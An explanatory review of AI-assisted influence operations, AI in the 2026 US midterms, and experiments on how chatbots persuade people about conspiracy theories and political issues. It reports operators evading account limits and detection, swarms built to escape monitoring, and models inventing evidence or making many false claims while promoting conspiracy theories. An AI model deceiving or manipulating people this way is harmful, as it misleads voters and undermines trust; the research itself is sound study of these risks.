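The last operation spread furthest because it broadcast by radio. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had founded the station in 2017. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write scripts that sounded local, draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and help score the staff's articles to decide whom to dismiss. Employees and contractors of Russian state media also used Claude to write articles and captions, some of which their outlets published or broadcast. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

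The forecasts about production have held up well. The French agency wrote for opposing political sides, apparently depending on who paid, so the propaganda-for-hire firms that forecasters expected do exist. In Bangladesh, one man's program produced 15 false headlines and three detailed stories at a time, and another program queued videos for YouTube. He rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. At Musser's estimate of $6.84 per replacement, which assumes Russian wages, 28 new accounts would have cost him about $190.

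Low reach in these reports does not prove that such operations usually fail. The companies catch some operations before they have built an audience, see little of what happens once the material is online, and cannot observe operators who run downloaded models on their own machines. They also have a commercial interest in presenting misuse as under control. But the reports also contain no evidence that these operations changed opinions, because nobody compared people who saw the material with similar people who did not.

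In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that had got further. An Iranian one used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and placed almost 100 of these with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Submitting to existing outlets gave the operators access to those outlets' readers, so they didn't have to build an audience of their own, as DC Weekly had tried to do.

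The other operation was Russian. It controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet AI wrote little of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of the published material appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Peace Data had used essentially the same method in 2020.

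### Swarms

In January 2026 Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* of more automated operations run by malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. These accounts could join a community, make small talk for weeks and then gradually introduce a political view. If one account's wording drew sympathetic replies, the others could adopt it within minutes.

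The main danger they describe is a false consensus, in which a swarm's hundreds of accounts look like independent people who all agree. Because the accounts vary what they write, they would be harder to detect than older bots. A swarm could also influence chatbots' answers by filling websites with material that developers later use to train language models. The researchers recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination and an independent observatory to share evidence.

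The article warns about what existing technology makes possible, but it does not measure any swarm's effect on opinion. Some of the components were in use by the summer of 2026. The software behind the Malaysian platform made each fake account behave like an ordinary user for a while before deployment, and regularly changed the account's internet address. The operators had also loaded census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 constituencies. Even so, the platform's dashboards mostly counted likes and views from fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister.

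A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization, came closer to the conversations the *Science* article describes. Its members shared an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) that kept a lasting memory of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. They also used AI to compile files on dozens of people inside Iran. The operation relied on the trust those contacts already had in the activist, so it avoided one of the obstacles Simon and Altay list. But a committee still approved content, and Anthropic could not confirm how many people the wider network reached or whether anyone changed their mind.

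### Texting American voters

Lawful political campaigns have also begun to use AI to converse with voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies that train chatbots to answer voters' texts in a candidate's voice. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. One company, Convos, promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. It said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of more than 100 for 2026.

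Another vendor, Vector Political, said in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5–10% of people respond, which would mean 125,000 to 250,000 people if each text went to someone different. The figures are compatible if many voters received several texts, or if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations. They come from a company selling its own product, and no outsider has confirmed them.

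Even 30,000 conversations would be a lot for a small team. In Miami, 56 deep canvassers reached 501 voters. But a text exchange may be only a few lines about taxes, and the vendors' figures for replies and conversation lengths do not show whether anyone changed their vote. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative, for example because they are committed supporters or enjoy arguing. An experiment could measure the effect of the texts by randomly assigning voters to a chatbot, a human volunteer or no text and comparing turnout or later survey answers.

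The chatbots also compete for attention with other political texts, which voters already dislike. One Ohio woman told Javaid that she received up to five a day and could not tell who was behind them. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company and so competes with the AI vendors, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to a bot. California and North Dakota require this disclosure in the first message. Others in the industry worry that a bot speaking for a candidate will give false information or that users will trick it into saying something appalling.

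### The midterms of November 2026

Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October in the 2026 US midterm cycle, compared with $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. The project considered its figure almost certainly too low. Shortly after the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

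The growth is real, but the exact multiple is unreliable because, as Brennen and colleagues showed, researchers probably missed a lot of AI content in 2024. The $187 million paid mainly to show the advertisements, which costs the same whether a film crew or AI made them. It was a small share of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all advertising in the midterm campaign. AI may have reduced the campaigns' production costs and let them show opponents in scenes that never happened. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

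Javaid (2026) says in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements did not sway voters. Republicans suffered heavy losses, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results show that AI advertisements do not guarantee victory, but they do not show that the advertisements had no effect, because Republicans might have done even worse without them. The average campaign advertisement has too small an effect to detect from an election result.

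AI can also influence voters through chatbots, without any campaign sending a message. So far few Americans use chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that 5–18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for advice on whom to vote for. Another researcher, Kevin Greene, found that chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92–95% of the time, with more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

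Search engines expose many more people to AI. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary above their search results, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source. Political groups have started to treat these answers as something to influence. Run for Something, on the left, has launched a service that tracks what language models write about candidates and recommends ways to change it. The Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, has studied which sources the models cite most often.

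## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots, 2024–2025

A person or AI writing a letter, advertisement or article has to guess what readers will object to. A leaflet against the theory that the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 might explain how burning jet fuel weakened the steel in the twin towers. That would not answer a reader whose doubts come from a third tower, which collapsed although no plane hit it. A canvasser could hear that doubt and respond to it, but few canvassers know the engineering. A chatbot can answer either point within seconds and ask what else bothers the reader.

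### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

Influential theories in psychology held that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs, and that evidence would therefore do little to change them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence had done little in earlier studies because it was too weak or too general. As an article from MIT Sloan points out, people can believe the same theory for quite different reasons, and someone who has never heard a particular argument is unprepared to rebut it.

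Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave this description to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to change the person's mind in three rounds of written conversation. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Discussing the theories with the model reduced belief in them by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale. The effect was still there two months later. Costello told Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, that the effect was four to five times larger than his team had expected, so they rechecked all their data.

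*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article by Costello and colleagues because they had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, according to Phelan in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers reported the problem to the journal themselves and said that a reanalysis upheld their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data they released in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts two months.

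*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out which features mattered. The effect persisted in most versions. The essential element was relevant facts and evidence, according to a summary of this research in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

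Costello, Rabb and colleagues also compared a conversation with a fixed text. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted with the model about something else. The arguments lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chats, and the list lowered it by about 1 point more. The list was not written to persuade and did not address anyone's particular theory, so the gap reflects argument and tailoring as well as the chance to reply.

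In the days after the assassination attempt on Trump, little was known about the gunman, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied more on asking people what evidence would support their suspicions and pointing out that missing information is not evidence of a plot. This had a modest effect, which suggests that a conversation can persuade without a large stock of facts. The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations protected people against later conspiracy theories. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, participants who had argued with the model had about half the odds of other participants of believing that the truth would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the planned test found no effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

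### Arguing people into one

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o, when permitted to lie, had almost the same effect (11.9 points up and 12.9 down). Arguing against the theories had an advantage only in producing very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory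 moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. It failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often arguing the opposite once it had begun to list accurate facts. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model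 that resists this use, but a propagandist can choose a different one.

People were more reluctant to spread the theories than to believe them. Participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the proportion willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. With the three models that followed instructions, arguments for a theory raised that proportion by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance.

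Immediately after the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the false claims, and belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. A real propagandist would not arrange such a correction. Because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct everyone they had misled, they could not measure how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. Their participants also began undecided, so the results do not show that a chatbot can convert a firm sceptic.

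### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences. The experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts referendum that year on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their preference again.

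The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came among the 500 people who discussed the Massachusetts referendum, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

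The pattern resembles Kalla and Broockman's results for human canvassers, who barely moved votes in general elections but did better in referendums. A likely reason is that new information matters most to people who know little already. Scientific American reports that the participants who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, whereas Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were running for elected office for the first time. But the four experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

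In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai take this to mean that AI persuasion can exploit gaps and imbalances in what models have learned, even if the operator tells them to be truthful. A campaign could therefore mislead voters without meaning to, and one side could do so more than the other.

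The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so disclosure alone did not prevent the effect. A warning about bias may be more effective. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message beforehand described it as biased against the participant's side. If politicians keep telling their supporters that a chatbot favours the other party, the chatbot may lose some of its influence over them.

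### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the largest of these studies, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues investigated why some chatbots persuade more than others. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, many of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated three statements about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then discussed the issue with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position, and rated the statements again. Participants had to exchange only two rounds of messages to get paid, but they averaged seven in nine minutes. The models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, totalling about 13,700 hours. A canvasser who spent 1,800 hours a year in conversation would need about seven and a half years to match that total.

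The researchers varied the model, its training, its prompt and the information it had about the participant. The table gives the average effect of each change, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Later post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect: openly available models | 2.3 |
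| Choosing replies by predicted effect: companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

A fixed message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the fixed messages. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

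Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. OpenAI has not said what it changed between the two, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model better at changing political opinions. A routine update can apparently add more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computation, which the researchers estimate would add 3.2 points.

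Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the study. This had no clear effect. The second, reward modelling, uses a separate model to score possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, so that it could predict the effect of a reply from the conversation so far. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the draft with the highest predicted effect. Selecting replies this way made the chatbot more persuasive without training the chatbot itself.

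Hackenburg and colleagues report that reward modelling helped the small model Llama-3.1-8B the most, raising its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. That increase is close to 51%, the largest the study found from post-training. It made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Proprietary models gained less, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the reward model's choice among them to make much difference.

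The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and escape the safeguards on commercial models. Llama-3.1-8B is small enough to run on a laptop, but the judge in the experiment was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations whose effects on people's views had been measured. A propagandist would need substitutes for both the judge and the conversations. Someone running chatbots at scale could collect conversations, but would still have to find out whether they had changed people's minds.

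The choice of prompt mattered almost as much as reward modelling. Each model received one of eight prompts. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible and produced a shift of 8.3 points. A prompt that emphasized facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27% more. Prompts that told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values or to use deep canvassing did worse than the simplest prompt. Deep canvassing had lasting effects when canvassers used it door to door in Miami, so the method may not be at fault, and people may simply care less about feeling heard by a machine.

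### Why personal information added so little

In one test of personalization, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In others, they added details such as age, gender, education and party, and used the information in post-training or to choose replies. Personalization increased the effect by an average of 0.43 points, compared with an effect of 8.5 points without it, and no method added more than 1 point.

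Earlier experiments, including those by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Matz and colleagues, had produced conflicting results on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive. In online debates organized by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had personal information about the person it was debating. The larger British study could detect differences these experiments would have missed, so the best current estimate is that AI personalization helps slightly.

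This is consistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which the model answered each believer's own reasons, because a chatbot without a personal profile can still respond to what people type. A profile only provides information in advance, and someone's age or party is a poor guide to what they will object to. Cambridge Analytica's supposed advantage was knowing voters before it contacted them, but a persuader in a conversation can ask them questions.

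### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended heavily on its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation. When they prompted the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness across all versions of the experiment.

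The researchers chose prompts at random, but they could not vary the number of claims without changing anything else. A model that tries to supply evidence may also write more clearly or stay closer to the subject. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise, at 0.77 with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts. The case that claim density increases persuasion is stronger because the two also rose together under reward modelling, and because the conspiracy experiments also suggested that evidence was what persuaded people.

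An AI system with web search rated 81% of the claims as more true than false, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Prompting the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The same model's share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Reward modelling also reduced accuracy in the openly available models, but only by about 2 percentage points.

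*How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests one possible explanation. A model asked for ever more claims may eventually run out of reliable ones and add weaker material. Unlike a human speaker, who can stop after making three good arguments, a model instructed to supply plenty of evidence keeps going.

If this is right, the errors are a by-product of quantity, and false claims need not be more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this, since conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once they adjusted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models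 differed much more in accuracy in the later conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. When promoting a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and Grok 4 82% of the time, yet Claude was at least as persuasive.

The British researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with its position. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot they studied. A user would therefore see about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

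### An experiment in which conversation added little

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about conversation. Its two experiments, run in May 2024, covered immigration (1,862 Americans) and politics in school classrooms (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the participant's background, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Control groups read or talked about board games.

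The persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The general message worked about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation, while the motivational interview was often the least effective. Argyle and colleagues conclude that a persuader has little reason to make the extra effort of holding a conversation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If conversation made a message 41% to 52% more persuasive, as it did in Britain, it would add only 1 to 2 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. The American experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could easily have missed such a gain. They had almost no chance of detecting a benefit from personalization, which would be at most 0.2 points at the British rate of about 5%. But limited sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, since some of the single messages were more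 persuasive than the conversations.

A more important difference may be what the conversations contained. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the psychological effect of taking part in a discussion, so they designed the general message, the tailored message and the direct conversation to make much the same arguments. They also told GPT-4 to imitate ordinary citizens' attempts at persuasion. In Britain, a nine-minute conversation could contain many more claims than a 200-word message. If conversation persuades mainly by delivering more evidence, keeping the arguments the same removes most of its advantage. The motivational interview's weak effect fits this explanation, because the researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments.

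The issues may also have mattered, because most Americans already have views on immigration and know the main arguments, whereas the 707 British issues included many that people seldom think about. The models differed too, since GPT-4 is older than most of the companies' models in the British study. On the other hand, Argyle and colleagues argued against every participant's existing view, which should have made their effects larger, since people who initially disagreed moved the most in the British study.

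In the British comparison, the conversation was also longer than the message, so its advantage may not have come from answering objections. Separating the two effects would require a third group that read a fixed text with as many claims as the conversation. If that text worked equally well, the chatbot's advantage would be that it gets people to read more, and a good pamphlet could be as persuasive if people read all of it. It is also unclear whether people would spend nine minutes on either without being paid.

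### When many claims are false

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* distinguishes the accumulation of factual claims in the British and election experiments from psychological manipulation. The distinction is too sharp, because an invented statistic can manipulate someone as effectively as a guilt trip. These chatbots deceive people into changing their minds if their false claims contribute to the persuasion. Inaccurate claims were found to be no more persuasive than accurate ones, but they could still contribute. If both are equally persuasive, the inaccurate 30% of the most persuasive chatbot's claims would account for almost 5 of its 15.9 points.

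People who define manipulation as trickery usually require the trickster to intend the victim's mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues told only one of their models to deceive, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, but the people who deploy it do have intentions. Suppose a campaign learns from tests that 30% of its chatbot's claims are wrong, but uses it anyway because it wins more votes than any other chatbot tested. The campaign has not chosen any particular lie, but it is relying on voters to believe false statements, which is closer to fraud than to an honest mistake.

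Manipulation can also mean bypassing people's judgement, but there is weaker evidence that chatbots do this. People who change their minds after hearing apparent evidence are using their judgement. But if the most persuasive chatbot talked for nine minutes, the study's average, it would make a claim every 24 seconds, including the time the other person spent reading and typing. Nobody can check claims that fast. Most of the claims would be true, but a voter could only decide whether to trust the chatbot as a whole.

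Counting false claims also misses deception that relies on true statements, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering. A chatbot arguing that the moon landings were fake could truthfully say that NASA had erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, without adding that other recordings survive. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, just 6% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were false, yet it still raised belief in the theories.

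A better test is whether people stay persuaded after they learn what was false or missing. In the conspiracy experiments, a correction eliminated the effect of arguments for the theories, while the effect of arguments against them remained. By this standard, only the arguments for the theories were manipulative, though the correction was itself a persuasive conversation with an AI model. Researchers could apply the same test to political chatbots by correcting the inaccurate claims after each conversation and then asking people for their opinion again.

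## AI compared with expert human persuaders and campaign advertisements

Most chatbot experiments up to 2025 compared chatbots with a fixed text or an unrelated chat. These experiments showed that chatbots can change people's minds, but not whether a good canvasser would have changed them more. In 2026 researchers published direct comparisons with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and real campaign advertisements.

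### Roughly level with ordinary people

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and language models. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate each other or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. GPT-4 clearly outperformed human opponents only when it was given details such as the participant's age and party. Its odds of winning greater agreement were then 81% higher than a human's. The researchers first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these details than without them, but they dropped this claim after correcting a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026).

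The humans in such experiments often had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid their human persuaders by results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a ten-question quiz while a partner pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. They gave the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). Its influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human partners' influence did not. These partners were also ordinary people recruited online, with no special skill at persuasion.

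### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited the most persuasive humans they could find and gave them time and money to prepare. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age or returning historic objects to other countries. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

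The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were prompted to focus on information. They moved opinion by an average of about 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. The table compares this with the results for four groups of humans.

| Human persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
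| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; about £8 a conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 a conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the persuader's effect to the AI's.

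Skill matters, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as ordinary people. But the AI systems' lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, did no better than the tournament winners, who had held about 13 for practice. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, though, so much of their experience may be of little use in a text chat.

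Some people may be far more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments. None of these estimates exceeded the AI average, and the highest was 9.9 points. This does not quite prove that no human could beat the AI. In the first experiment, each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person precisely, and the statistical method pulled every estimate towards the average for that person's group. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such estimates if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

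AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable (at the 75th). This difference may arise partly because someone who begins at 85 out of 100 can move up by only 15 points.

### Coaching the debaters

The researchers brought back 43 of the debaters to see whether they could improve by studying the AI, as human players of some board games have done with the programs that beat them. The debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, read its prompt and see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

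The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The debaters had evidently learned the AI's technique, but they could not type fast enough to use it much more.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' 54-word replies took about 95 seconds each, or 34 words a minute, while the AI's 294-word replies arrived in less than a second. In a conversation with six replies, a debater would write about 320 words, and the other person would spend nine and a half minutes, most of the conversation, waiting for them. The AI would write about 1,760 words with almost no wait, so the other person could spend the time reading them, which would take around seven minutes at 240 words a minute.

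The researchers then tested what happened when the AI lost this advantage in throughput. They delayed its replies by an average of about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words, both close to the debaters' figures. Delaying a message is easy, but language models follow instructions about length only loosely. Each day the researchers therefore reset the length they asked for to

ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

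Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of its planned conversations it has completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the next prompt sets a target of (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. Repeating this correction brings the final average close to 51 words, even though individual messages vary in length.

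The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both dropped by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation dropped by roughly half as much.

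This supports the 2025 finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues is also consistent with this finding. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal details, it was no more persuasive than they were.

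### Claims, length or speed

The speed test shows that throughput matters, but not that the number of claims is the reason. Shorter messages contain fewer claims, but also fewer explanations, examples and answers to objections. A wait of a minute and a half may also make people lose interest. Separating these causes would require testing an AI that writes long messages slowly, one that writes short messages instantly, and one that writes long messages with few claims.

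The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI and compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, although this too could be due to chance. Perhaps 12 claims in about 300 words leave no room to explain why any of them matters. The unrestricted AI used about twice as many words per claim.

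Another explanation is that people defend their views less when talking to a chatbot. In Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. People tend to think a chatbot's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Because they don't defend their own view, they become more open to the other one.

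This could have influenced the speed test. Nobody told the participants which partners were AI systems, but a 294-word reply that arrives within a second is a strong hint. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human, so they may have argued with it more. Counting the objections they raised in each version would show whether they did.

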